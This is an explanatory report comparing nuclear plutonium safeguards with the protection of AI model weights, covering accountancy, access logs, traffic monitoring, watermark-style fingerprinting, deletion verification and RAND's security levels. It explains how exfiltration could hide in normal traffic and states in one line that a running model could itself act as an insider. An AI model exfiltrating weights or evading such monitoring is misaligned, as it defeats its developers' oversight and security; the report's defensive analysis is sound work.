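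An accident at THORP, a British reprocessing plant, tested how quickly accounts reveal a large loss. A pipe leading to a measuring tank leaked about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, but the liquid stayed inside the plant. Staff who kept the plutonium accounts noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the company confirmed the leak a month later. The accounting staff noticed the problem before the safety staff did because several leak detectors were not working.

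The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within one month. Lyman judges THORP against this goal, which the European inspectors at the plant also used. The leaked liquid still contained fission products, so the IAEA's three-month goal for irradiated material may be a fairer test, but the accountants missed that goal too. The loss was about 24 times the amount they should have been able to detect, and nobody was trying to hide it. Four years earlier, the operator and the European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational".

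### How inspectors compensate for poor measurements

Critics conclude from such figures that nobody can safeguard a large reprocessing plant properly. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimated that a state with such a plant could take one significant quantity in about a month without detection. Under the assumptions behind the table above, a state that did this every month for a year would take 96 kg and face about a one-in-three chance of an alarm, while one that stopped after the first month would face almost no extra risk. Cochran also notes that the one-month detection goal is longer than the IAEA's own conversion time for plutonium metal, so even inspectors who met the goal might raise the alarm too late.

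The IAEA accepts that accountancy cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity at Rokkasho. Shirley Johnson, who ran its safeguards project there, has written that the agency therefore needs additional measures. Inspectors put seals on tanks and cameras over the pools where spent fuel waits for reprocessing. They take their own samples, and they can arrive at short notice. They also track the levels in the tanks over time, so that a withdrawal would appear as an unexplained drop on a particular day.

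*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes an early form of process monitoring at a small German plant in Karlsruhe. Inspectors copied readings by hand from paper charts that recorded activity in 25 tanks. On several occasions the charts helped them resolve a discrepancy or confirm what the operator had told them. The readings came from the operator's own instruments, but it would have been difficult to falsify many charts consistently. The plant produced only about 300 kg of plutonium a year. With a 1 percent uncertainty, the smallest loss that ordinary accountancy could detect was about 10 kg, so accountancy alone nearly met the detection goal.

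This experience shows that process monitoring can explain discrepancies, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a determined state. Kuperman and colleagues object that cameras and seals cannot cover all the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant, and that inspectors at Rokkasho share a laboratory with the operator, who might tamper with samples. The IAEA also relies on finding any secret plant where a state would process stolen material, and that plant might be abroad. Still, a state would have to defeat several independent checks at once, which is harder than hiding 8 kg of plutonium in the measurement error.

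### Why the balance always closes for a file

Cameras and tank monitors can detect plutonium being removed, and a material balance can detect the resulting shortage. Stealing model weights by copying them leaves no shortage. If a company has 100 authorised copies of a model and a thief copies one of them, whether once or a thousand times, the company still has 100 copies. It has recorded no receipts or shipments, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 100 + 0 − 0 − 100 = 0.

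More accurate measurement would not help detect a theft of weights. A company can already check a file far more precisely than anyone can measure plutonium, by computing its hash, a short string of characters that is practically certain to change if anyone alters the file. Comparing hashes can confirm that all 100 copies are present and complete, as perfect instruments could for a store of sealed plutonium cans, but it can't reveal whether anyone has made another copy.

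A plutonium shortage also stays in the accounts, so inspectors could ask Japan in 2003 about a gap that had built up at Tokai since 1977. Copying model weights does not change them, so examining them a year later would not reveal the theft. Detecting the theft requires recording the copying as it happens.

The lack of a unit for weights is also a problem for proposals to create an AI version of the IAEA. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that testers can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A hash does not help, because it identifies a file without showing what the model can do.

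### What else copying changes

Someone who steals plutonium in small amounts has to succeed many times to collect 8 kg, and each attempt gives the guards another chance to detect the theft. A thief may also have to move a large model in pieces, but needs only one complete copy. The thief can then make as many more copies as storage allows, and so gains nothing by stealing the same model again.

A large stock of weights therefore creates a different kind of risk, because each copy may give a thief another place to steal from. If each of 100 sites had a 1 percent chance of a theft in a given year, and the sites were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. One theft would be as bad as a hundred, at least if the first thief shared the weights.

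Recovering stolen weights is also less conclusive than recovering stolen plutonium. If police find 8 kg of stolen plutonium, they can compare it with the amount missing to establish whether the thief has any left. If they find a drive containing stolen weights, they know only that they have found one copy, and the thief may have sent others abroad. A negotiated return of weights is almost worthless because it is hard to prove that someone has deleted a file.

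Fast detection also matters more for model weights than for plutonium. The IAEA's detection goals assume that a warning may leave time to find the material or put pressure on the state before a weapon exists. A thief with a fast connection can send a whole model to another country within minutes. An owner who discovers the theft a month later is too late to keep the model from the thief, but can still close the security gap before its next model is ready. Defenders can repair the software that the stolen model is best at attacking, and governments can work out who took it.

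### What could replace the balance?

The remaining options resemble the IAEA's seals and cameras more than its accounts. The simplest is an access log, which records which person or program opened the weights, on which machine and when. A good log would reveal an employee who opened a model for no work-related reason and help investigators reconstruct a theft they already suspected. It would usually not show where the data went next. A thief who controlled an authorised account would look like its owner, and one with an administrator's powers might be able to edit the log.

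False alarms are as much of a problem for model weights as they are at a reprocessing plant. If people and machines open the weights 10,000 times a day and an automatic system wrongly flags one opening in 1,000, security staff have ten false alarms to investigate each day. They can reduce that number by limiting who may open the weights. Because files are easy to copy, they can also plant worthless decoys that nobody has a reason to touch, so that almost any attempt to open one deserves attention.

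A register of authorised copies would record where each one is and who is responsible for it. Compiling it would probably uncover old backups and test versions that staff had forgotten, and deleting these would leave fewer places to steal from. Regular checks would also reveal whether an authorised copy had disappeared or changed. However, the register would not include stolen copies, and a thief could defeat a search for the file's hash by storing the weights at slightly lower precision, which changes the hash but leaves the model almost as capable.

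Registries work better for the chips that run models, because a chip can be in only one place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares chip registries to nuclear material accountancy and considers them feasible in the near term. If inspectors found 1,000 chips missing, they would know that someone could be running models in secret, but not which models. A thief could also run a stolen model on a single server bought or rented legally.

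Hardware attestation would give inspectors evidence about what authorised machines are doing. Some AI chips contain a secret key, built in at the factory, that they can use to sign a report on the software they have loaded. A developer or inspector can check the signature and learn whether someone has replaced the approved software with a version that copies the weights. Ansari judges that using attestation to verify AI workloads still requires research. The version on Nvidia's H100 was built for single chips, but a frontier model needs many. Attackers have also repeatedly found ways around similar protections on ordinary processors.

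Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. IAEA seals work on the same principle, but they protect containers that the material has to stay in. Attestation covers only the machines in the scheme, so the authorised chips would record nothing unusual once an unprotected copy of the weights was on a thief's own computer.

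Monitoring outgoing traffic is the closest equivalent to measuring plutonium, because it gives inspectors a quantity to compare with an expected value. Ansari notes that the large size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice. The text a model produces takes up very little space in comparison. A server that produces 4,000 word-pieces a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 1.4 gigabytes a day. It would take about two years to send a terabyte, so a sudden transfer of that size from one server should be obvious even if it is encrypted.

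A patient thief can hide a transfer within the normal variation in traffic, just as someone might hide a diversion of plutonium at Rokkasho. A company with 1,000 such servers sends out about 1.4 terabytes of text a day. A thief who added 10 gigabytes a day would increase the total by only 0.7 percent and have the whole model in 100 days. Monitoring each server separately would make this much harder, as smaller material balance areas do for plutonium, unless the thief spread the transfer across all the servers. Traffic monitoring would also not detect an employee carrying out a drive, or distillation, in which someone trains another model on answers that the company sent out deliberately.

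If nobody notices the copying, the owner may still recognise the model later by its outputs. During training, a developer can teach a model to give a strange answer to a secret question. If an unrelated model would give that answer once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of it giving the secret answers to three independent questions would be one in a billion. Similarities in ordinary answers can also reveal where a model came from. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model that resembled those of Mistral, a French AI company, and people who tried it soon suspected its origin. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked an older model.

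That leak was easy to investigate because anyone could download the model and query it. If an intelligence service used stolen weights only on its own computers, the owner would be unable to query them. Thieves can also train a model further to weaken the planted answers, and a distilled model may resemble the original even though nobody stole a file. Tracing by outputs is therefore more useful against people who sell or publish stolen weights than against the states best able to steal a frontier model.

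Detecting a secret copy made by the owner is harder than helping the owner detect a theft. IAEA inspectors take their own measurements because the state running a plant may itself be diverting plutonium. An AI company or government that wanted a secret extra copy could make one from its own files and leave the transfer out of its logs. Outside inspectors would need tamper-evident monitoring equipment on every connection out of the building, and some way of checking what people carried out. Ansari considers visits to data centres feasible now, but inspectors who arrived after the copying would find the original files unchanged.

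## Does the danger fade with time, and can a stock be destroyed?

Plutonium decays far too slowly for a stolen stock to become harmless with age. Model weights do not decay at all, but newer models overtake them within months, which removes part of the danger. Inspectors can check that plutonium has been disposed of, although the work takes decades and a lot of money. Model weights can be deleted in seconds, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

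### How fast plutonium decays

An isotope's half-life is the time in which half of its atoms decay. For an isotope with half-life *T*, the share left after *t* years is

share left = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so (1/2)^(50/24,100), or 99.9 percent, of it remains after 50 years. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so (1/2)^(50/14.3), or about 9 percent, of it remains after the same period.

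How much a stock changes therefore depends on its mix of isotopes. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors is 50 to 60 percent plutonium-239, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues). The table shows how 100 kg of this plutonium, with a typical mix of isotopes, changes over the 50 years after separation.

| Isotope | Half-life (years) | At separation (kg) | After 50 years (kg) |
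|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-238 | 88 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 | 56 | 55.9 |
| Plutonium-240 | 6,560 | 24 | 23.9 |
| Plutonium-241 | 14.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
| Plutonium-242 | 375,000 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 88.2 |

The batch loses about 12 percent of its plutonium, and nearly all of the loss is plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Americium-241 has a half-life of about 430 years, so after 50 years the batch contains about 10 kg of it. Plutonium mostly emits alpha particles, which a glove stops, but americium also emits gamma rays that pass through the glove. Old civil plutonium is therefore harder to handle than fresh plutonium, and a fuel factory must add shielding or remove the americium first. British Pugwash (2009), a group of scientists concerned with arms control, lists "the americium in-growth problem" among the objections to burning plutonium as fuel.

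The americium does not protect old plutonium the way fission products protect spent fuel. According to a UK Parliament briefing, the radiation at the surface of storage canisters is low enough for people to handle them without dangerous exposure. A state with a suitable chemical plant could also remove the americium and have nearly as much plutonium as it started with. Weapons-grade plutonium contains so little plutonium-241 that it hardly changes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) reports that France intends to make new weapons, as necessary, from plutonium released when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

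The packaging wears out long before the plutonium decays. Sellafield, Britain's main plutonium site, is building a £1 billion plant to repackage its stock, according to *NuClear Science* (2025) from UKNNL, the country's national nuclear laboratory. Some of the old plutonium oxide contains chlorine from PVC bags that have broken down since the 1970s.

A file needs some upkeep too, because storage drives fail after some years. But a holder can copy the file exactly to a new drive for almost nothing. Both stocks therefore last as long as someone maintains them, and they differ little in physical decay over the decades that governments plan for.

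### How fast newer models overtake an old one

A frontier model's weights can stay the same, but the model still falls behind as newer ones improve. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data up to September 2026, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

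OpenAI's o1 was the best model in December 2024, with a score of 142.7. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, about 20 points higher. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 169 in December 2026. A thief who stole o1 on release day would still have the whole model, but it would be far from the best available.

A more important date for judging the theft is when someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, because the stolen file then gives its holder little that other people cannot download. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

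The two figures do not fit together well. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close. Progress comes in jumps, which may explain part of the difference. Individual scores are also uncertain by two or three points, or about two months of progress. Taken at face value, the scores make the lag look longer than four months. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and no open-weight model matched it until April 2026, eight months later.

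Other testers have found similar gaps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. About half a year is a reasonable overall estimate, though it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

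The hardware needed for a given level of ability also shrinks. In April 2026 Google published Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that scored 142.4, almost the same as o1's score sixteen months earlier. Its 31 billion weights take up about 16 GB at half a byte each, so it can run on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI had estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year, so Gemma took a little longer than expected.

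North Korea's 40 kg of plutonium are no less threatening because Russia has thousands of times as much, or because another country has separated more since. A stolen frontier model, by contrast, gives the thief a lead of about six months over people who wait for a free equivalent, and that lead disappears even if nobody recovers the file.

That estimate assumes that companies keep improving their models and that some keep publishing the weights. If progress slowed or open-weight developers stopped publishing, a stolen model would keep its lead longer. The lag could also differ between abilities. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

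### What an old model can still do

An old model is less useful against a rival with a newer one, for example when two intelligence services compete. But it can do as much harm as before to a target whose defences have not changed. A model that could break into a small hospital's computers in 2026 could still do so in 2030 if the hospital had not updated its software.

The lag gives defenders time to change that. AISI describes it as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before comparable models become available without safeguards. Once an organisation has fixed every weakness that a particular model can find, that model poses little threat to it. Few organisations will manage this, and some will not install the fixes at all.

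The fixes can help attackers at first, because developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before the updated program reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases. Each exploit required one click by the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop. GLM-5.3 was several months behind the frontier, but it could do this because the fixes had already revealed where the weaknesses were.

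Defences against biological weapons would probably improve more slowly than defences against hacking. Governments can stockpile vaccines, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, but a whole population can't be protected as quickly as computers can be updated. If a model gives real help with a dangerous virus, that help may therefore stay useful for longer than its help with hacking.

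An old model may also become more capable in practice, for example if its users let it work for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex the figure was 3.1 hours. It rose to 10.5 hours when researchers repeated the failed tasks with a larger budget of 10 million tokens. Because they repeated only the failures, some of the gain may come from having a second chance, but an attacker can try again too. As computing gets cheaper, more holders will be able to afford the larger budget.

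Further training can also improve a model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of the improvement to additional training. It came out only two months after GLM-5.2. A thief would need skilled people and suitable data to do the same, but would not have to repeat the original training run. Methods invented after the theft would work on the stolen weights.

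Prices also fall, although the best evidence concerns new models. AISI compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, which may differ from the true cost of running the models. The comparison shows how quickly a given ability can become cheaper. Cheaper chips would also reduce the cost of running an old model's weights.

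Few people would bother to improve an old stolen model if they could download a better one for free. The theft then matters less, but people can still do harm with a model of that standard. A company may reasonably spend less on guarding a two-year-old model, provided that open-weight models have matched it in the areas that cause concern. A model with an unusual ability in biology, for example, might need protection long after others had overtaken it in general tests.

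Nearly all the danger from plutonium lasts. Nobody has found a way to make a city withstand a nuclear explosion, so a weapon built to a 1945 design would do about as much damage today as one did then.

### What happened to the plans to dispose of plutonium

Since waiting does not help, governments have looked for ways to dispose of plutonium. The only practical way to destroy it is to split its atoms in a reactor, and ordinary reactors destroy only part of the plutonium in their fuel. The rest ends up in spent fuel, where fission products protect it again. The alternative is to bury the plutonium in a waste form from which it is hard to recover. Specialists call both methods disposition.

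Britain, which owns the world's largest civil stock of plutonium, announced in January 2025 that it would immobilise the material, locking it into a stable solid that can later go into a deep underground repository. The government wanted to put the plutonium "beyond reach", as Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025) record. Since 2011 it had preferred to use the plutonium in mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. But no British reactor project uses plutonium fuel, and the country's MOX plant closed in 2011, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Plutonium* (2025).

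The work has barely begun. By December 2025, staff at Sellafield had processed the first of about 400 cans of plutonium residue, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *UK achieves first plutonium milestone*. Most of the stock is oxide powder that existing methods cannot process, so the authority first has to develop the technology. The government has provided £154 million over five years for this and expects the main construction to start around the end of the decade. The full programme will take many decades and covers only the plutonium that Britain owns, while almost 22 tonnes at Sellafield belong to Japan.

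The United States had a working method for disposing of surplus plutonium, called dilute and dispose, but stopped using it. Workers mixed the plutonium with another material and sent it to an underground repository in New Mexico, where the first shipment arrived in 2022. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* lists 4.7 tonnes of American plutonium as disposed of by 2022 and 5.3 tonnes by 2024, or 0.3 tonnes a year. At that rate, the United States would need more than a century to keep its promise to Russia to eliminate 34 tonnes, although the programme was new and might have become faster.

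In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt the programme, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. The government now wants companies to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. IPFM's *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) reports that 19.7 tonnes are on offer, about 7.1 tonnes of them weapons-grade. In May 2026 the department began negotiating with five companies, including SHINE, and it says that they will pay for their own plants and must submit detailed security plans (Department of Energy, 2026).

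Three Democratic members of Congress argue that the plan makes little economic sense, raises the risk of theft, and undermines American efforts to discourage other countries from reprocessing (Clarke, 2026, *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*). Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, also warned that plutonium fuels could encourage states without nuclear weapons to develop technology useful for making them.

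The department's plan would destroy some plutonium if the companies finished their reactors and ran them for long enough. Until then, it would move plutonium from government sites to private ones. The department may still dilute and bury some of the plutonium, according to IPFM.

Russia has left the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, on which the American promise depended. The two countries signed it in 2000, and each later committed to eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium that it no longer needed for defence. Russia suspended its part in 2016, largely because the United States had changed its disposition method from MOX fuel to dilution without Russia's consent. Russia had complained that diluted plutonium could be recovered later. In October 2025 President Putin signed a law that ended Russia's participation.

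According to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the agreement had never been in force, because Russia did not officially publish its ratification law. Kristensen and Korda think the 2025 withdrawal law may have ended Russia's promise not to use 25 tonnes of this plutonium in weapons. IPFM disagrees, because a 2016 presidential decree separately prohibits any military use and the new law does not revoke it. But a president can withdraw that decree, and the plutonium is still in store. In the 25 years between the signing and Russia's exit, it lost less than 0.1 percent of its plutonium-239 through decay.

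Meanwhile, the civil plutonium stock keeps growing. The total countries declared to the IAEA rose by about 5 tonnes in 2024, mostly because France and Russia separated more than they used. That increase is more than 15 times what the United States was burying each year.

### What inspectors can check

Disposition is slow, but other countries can verify it. Inspectors can count and measure the cans that go into a plant, watch the process, and seal the containers that come out. Measurements are less accurate once the plutonium is in waste, but inspectors can compensate by measuring it beforehand and tracking each container afterwards.

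Outsiders cannot easily prove that a state has no plutonium beyond what it has declared. Friess and colleagues estimate Russia's weapons stock at 88 tonnes, give or take 8 tonnes, and 8 tonnes is 1,000 significant quantities. If Russia declared 80 tonnes and destroyed all of it under supervision, outsiders could not be sure whether it had hidden another 8 tonnes or never made them.

Destroying part of a plutonium stock is still useful. If Russia destroyed 34 tonnes and secretly kept 8, it would have 34 tonnes less than before. Deleting 99 of 100 copies of a model reduces the number of places where a thief could steal it, but whoever holds the last copy loses no ability and can make another 99 in an afternoon. Verified deletion therefore achieves little disarmament unless it is complete, and completeness is the hardest thing for inspectors to establish, even for plutonium.

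### Can anyone prove that weights are gone?

Deleting a model from a single machine is easy. The owner can overwrite the file, or encrypt the weights from the start and later destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. Destroying the key works only if nobody has kept a copy of it or saved the weights unencrypted. Unencrypted copies are hard to rule out because a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

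An outside inspector can check that a machine no longer holds the weights by sending it enough random data to fill all of its storage and then asking for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it has no room left for the weights. For a server with 100 terabytes of storage and a 10-gigabit connection, sending the data takes about 22 hours. The test works only if the inspector knows how much storage the machine has and can prevent it from passing the data to another machine. It cannot detect copies stored elsewhere, such as on a separate drive.

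"Machine unlearning" means changing a model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data or can no longer do a particular task. Regulators are interested because a company may have trained a model on personal data it had no right to use, and retraining the whole model is expensive. Most of this research does not address how to destroy a stock of weights.

*TrustErase* (2026) proposes a way to check such a change. A trusted authority trains the model and builds its weights from two parts, *W*₀ + *BCA*. The authority keeps *A* and *B* secret, while *C*, called a passport, depends on the task the user wants. When the user submits a model, the authority works out which *C* it contains and compares the model's behaviour with that of a reference model built from the correct *C*. If the two agree closely enough, the authority accepts that the user has carried out the unlearning correctly.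 But the check applies only to the submitted model, so a user could keep the original on another computer and still pass.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that a model has unlearned data without revealing the weights. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. The developer proves that the original training was genuine, that the unlearning removed the data, and that the data is no longer in the training set. According to the paper, the method does not verify that the company has put the updated model into service. A user therefore cannot tell from the proof which model is answering, or whether the older one still exists.

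Researchers who study international agreements on AI have concentrated on models and computers that the parties declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests secure audit trails, which would record every change to a model so that inspectors could confirm they were testing the version in use. It also warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for checks between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides compliance into separate claims for inspectors to verify, and includes accounting for AI computing power. Such accounting could help reveal a secretly kept model running on a large scale, but not a copy in storage.

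Deletion certificates can work in principle for one kind of information, messages encoded in quantum states. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and cryptographers have used this to design messages whose recipient can prove that they have given up the chance to read them. Such a message is somewhat like plutonium, in that its holder cannot simply copy it. But model weights are ordinary data, and a quantum certificate cannot account for ordinary copies.

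The most convincing evidence of deletion would come from controls that were in place before the model existed. Suppose a developer trained a model only on machines that encrypted the weights, kept the keys in tamper-evident hardware and recorded every transfer. Inspectors who had watched this system from the first day could witness the destruction of the keys and would have good reason to believe that no copy remained. If they arrived a year after training, they would have to trust the developer's account of that year. Inspectors who arrive late at a plutonium store, by contrast, can still measure what is there and supervise its disposal.

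## How well is each stock guarded?

Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen weights, so preventing theft matters even more for weights than for plutonium. But plutonium is much better protected. States have been refining their rules for guarding it for half a century, and most of it sits in vaults that few people enter. The leading AI companies can probably keep out ordinary criminals, but Anthropic concedes that no frontier developer, itself included, can reliably stop the most capable states.

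### How states protect plutonium

The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection divide nuclear material into three categories by how useful it would be for building a weapon. For separated plutonium, the category depends on weight.

| Category | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|
| I (strictest protection) | 2 kg or more |
| II | More than 500 g but less than 2 kg |
| III | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |

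The threshold for Category I is a quarter of a significant quantity, so the strictest measures apply well before a site holds enough plutonium for a weapon. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors falls in Category II, even if it contains tonnes of plutonium, because its radiation makes it hard to steal.

Category I material belongs in a strong room within an inner area, inside a fenced and patrolled site. Few people may enter the inner area, and under the two-person rule nobody works there alone, so an employee who wanted to steal plutonium would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Guards search people and vehicles on the way out. Portal detectors pick up the radiation from small amounts of plutonium, and metal detectors can reveal shielding that might hide it.

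These measures have to give the guards enough time to respond. A site can stop a theft in progress if

delay after the first alarm > time the guards need to arrive

If the walls and doors that remain when an alarm sounds would hold intruders for 20 minutes and the guards need 10 to respond, they have 10 minutes to spare. A thick wall without an alarm offers little protection, because intruders can take as long as they need to get through it. Each state defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers its sites must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and help from insiders. The IAEA recommends that Category I sites test their defences at least once a year, for example with mock attacks.

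Even expensive defences can fail. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. The site had alarms and armed guards, but some cameras were broken and the guards were used to false alarms. The activists did not enter the building, and it is unclear how far a well-equipped group could have gone.

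Plutonium is also harder to guard when its owner uses it. France sends plutonium oxide by road from its reprocessing plant in Normandy to a fuel factory in the south. In February 2003 Greenpeace activists worked out the route and blocked one of the trucks in Chalon-sur-Saône. The American plan to give surplus plutonium to private companies would also require transporting it.

### What thieves have taken

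States report losses and seizures of nuclear and other radioactive material to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. They reported about 4,400 incidents from 1993 through 2024, of which about 350 were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. Only a few involved plutonium, mostly in gram quantities or less.

German police made the largest known seizure of plutonium at Munich airport in August 1994, when they found about 363 g in luggage from a Moscow flight. That is less than 5 percent of a significant quantity, and a site holding so little would need only Category III protection. Undercover agents had posed as buyers, so critics accused the German authorities of creating the demand.

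A theft of highly enriched uranium shows more clearly how someone can get past the guards. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg over several months. He took small amounts at a time, which the institute counted as normal losses. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested some of his acquaintances for a different theft. The nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan concluded in 2014 that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of weapons-usable material whose circumstances are known.

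The database probably misses some thefts, since states report voluntarily and can only report what they discover. But no public evidence suggests that a thief has ever obtained enough plutonium for a weapon.

AI has no comparable official record. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked beyond recovery by 2024. The two were Meta's LLaMA, which the company shared with selected researchers in 2023 before someone posted the weights online, and a Mistral model leaked by a customer's employee. Both leaks, like the known nuclear thefts, came from people trusted with the material. They became public because the people responsible published the files. An intelligence service that stole a model would keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence of good security for weights than for plutonium.

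### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the most widely used scale for rating how well companies protect model weights. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
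| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

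Each security level resembles a design basis threat, but the attackers it describes rely much more on hacking than on force. The SL5 attacker has a thousand times the SL3 attacker's budget, along with secret tools and access that a state has built up over decades.

RAND based the levels on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, to work out which defences each level would need. A company can check whether it has installed those defences, but it can't easily test whether they would stop a billion-dollar operation by a foreign state.

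The IAEA's categories grade nuclear material, so a site manager with 3 kg of separated plutonium can look up the protection it needs. RAND's security levels grade the defences instead, and there is no agreed table of which models need SL3 and which need SL5. An AI company therefore has to decide for itself how dangerous its model is. RAND leaves this choice open, but suggests considering the model's capabilities, the threat they pose to national security, and whether people can already get similar capabilities elsewhere.

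Some of RAND's most urgent recommendations for protecting weights resemble the safeguards used for plutonium: keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, watching for malicious insiders, and hiring outside experts to test the defences. RAND thought companies could do most of this within about a year. It also recommended confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while a model is running, but considered this harder.

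RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the strongest attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install.

### What the SL5 standard adds

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a more detailed plan for the highest level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The group wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. This first draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting, which companies have to plan years ahead.

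Thiergart and colleagues would put the most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay on that network in "weight enclaves", separate groups of machines that run only software the company has tested and approved. Each enclave would be at a single site. Researchers could run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, but they could not write and try out code inside an enclave.

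The buildings would resemble those the US government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. They would have no windows if safety rules allowed, no wireless devices, and double doors that let people through one at a time. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the racks of machines inside an enclave would need shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power.

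The rules for staff also resemble those for plutonium. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present whenever anyone was in the protected area, and anyone without that clearance would need an escort. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights. A private company has no access to government files, so Thiergart and colleagues doubt that it can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents. They say that governments may have to help.

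Searching people at the exit is harder for model weights than for plutonium. A memory card that holds a terabyte is about the size of a fingernail and emits no radiation, so no portal detector can show whether it contains a model. The standard is therefore meant to prevent the weights from leaving the machines in readable form. Chips would keep the weights encrypted except inside the processor and its protected memory, and would run only approved code.

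Companies cannot yet buy chips that meet all these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer around them, and that the makers of such hardware do not promise it will withstand physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add new security features. The draft also leaves questions open, including how strong the shielding must be and whether a company can safely connect distant sites.

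A running model could also act as an insider itself, which plutonium cannot do.

### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at SL3.

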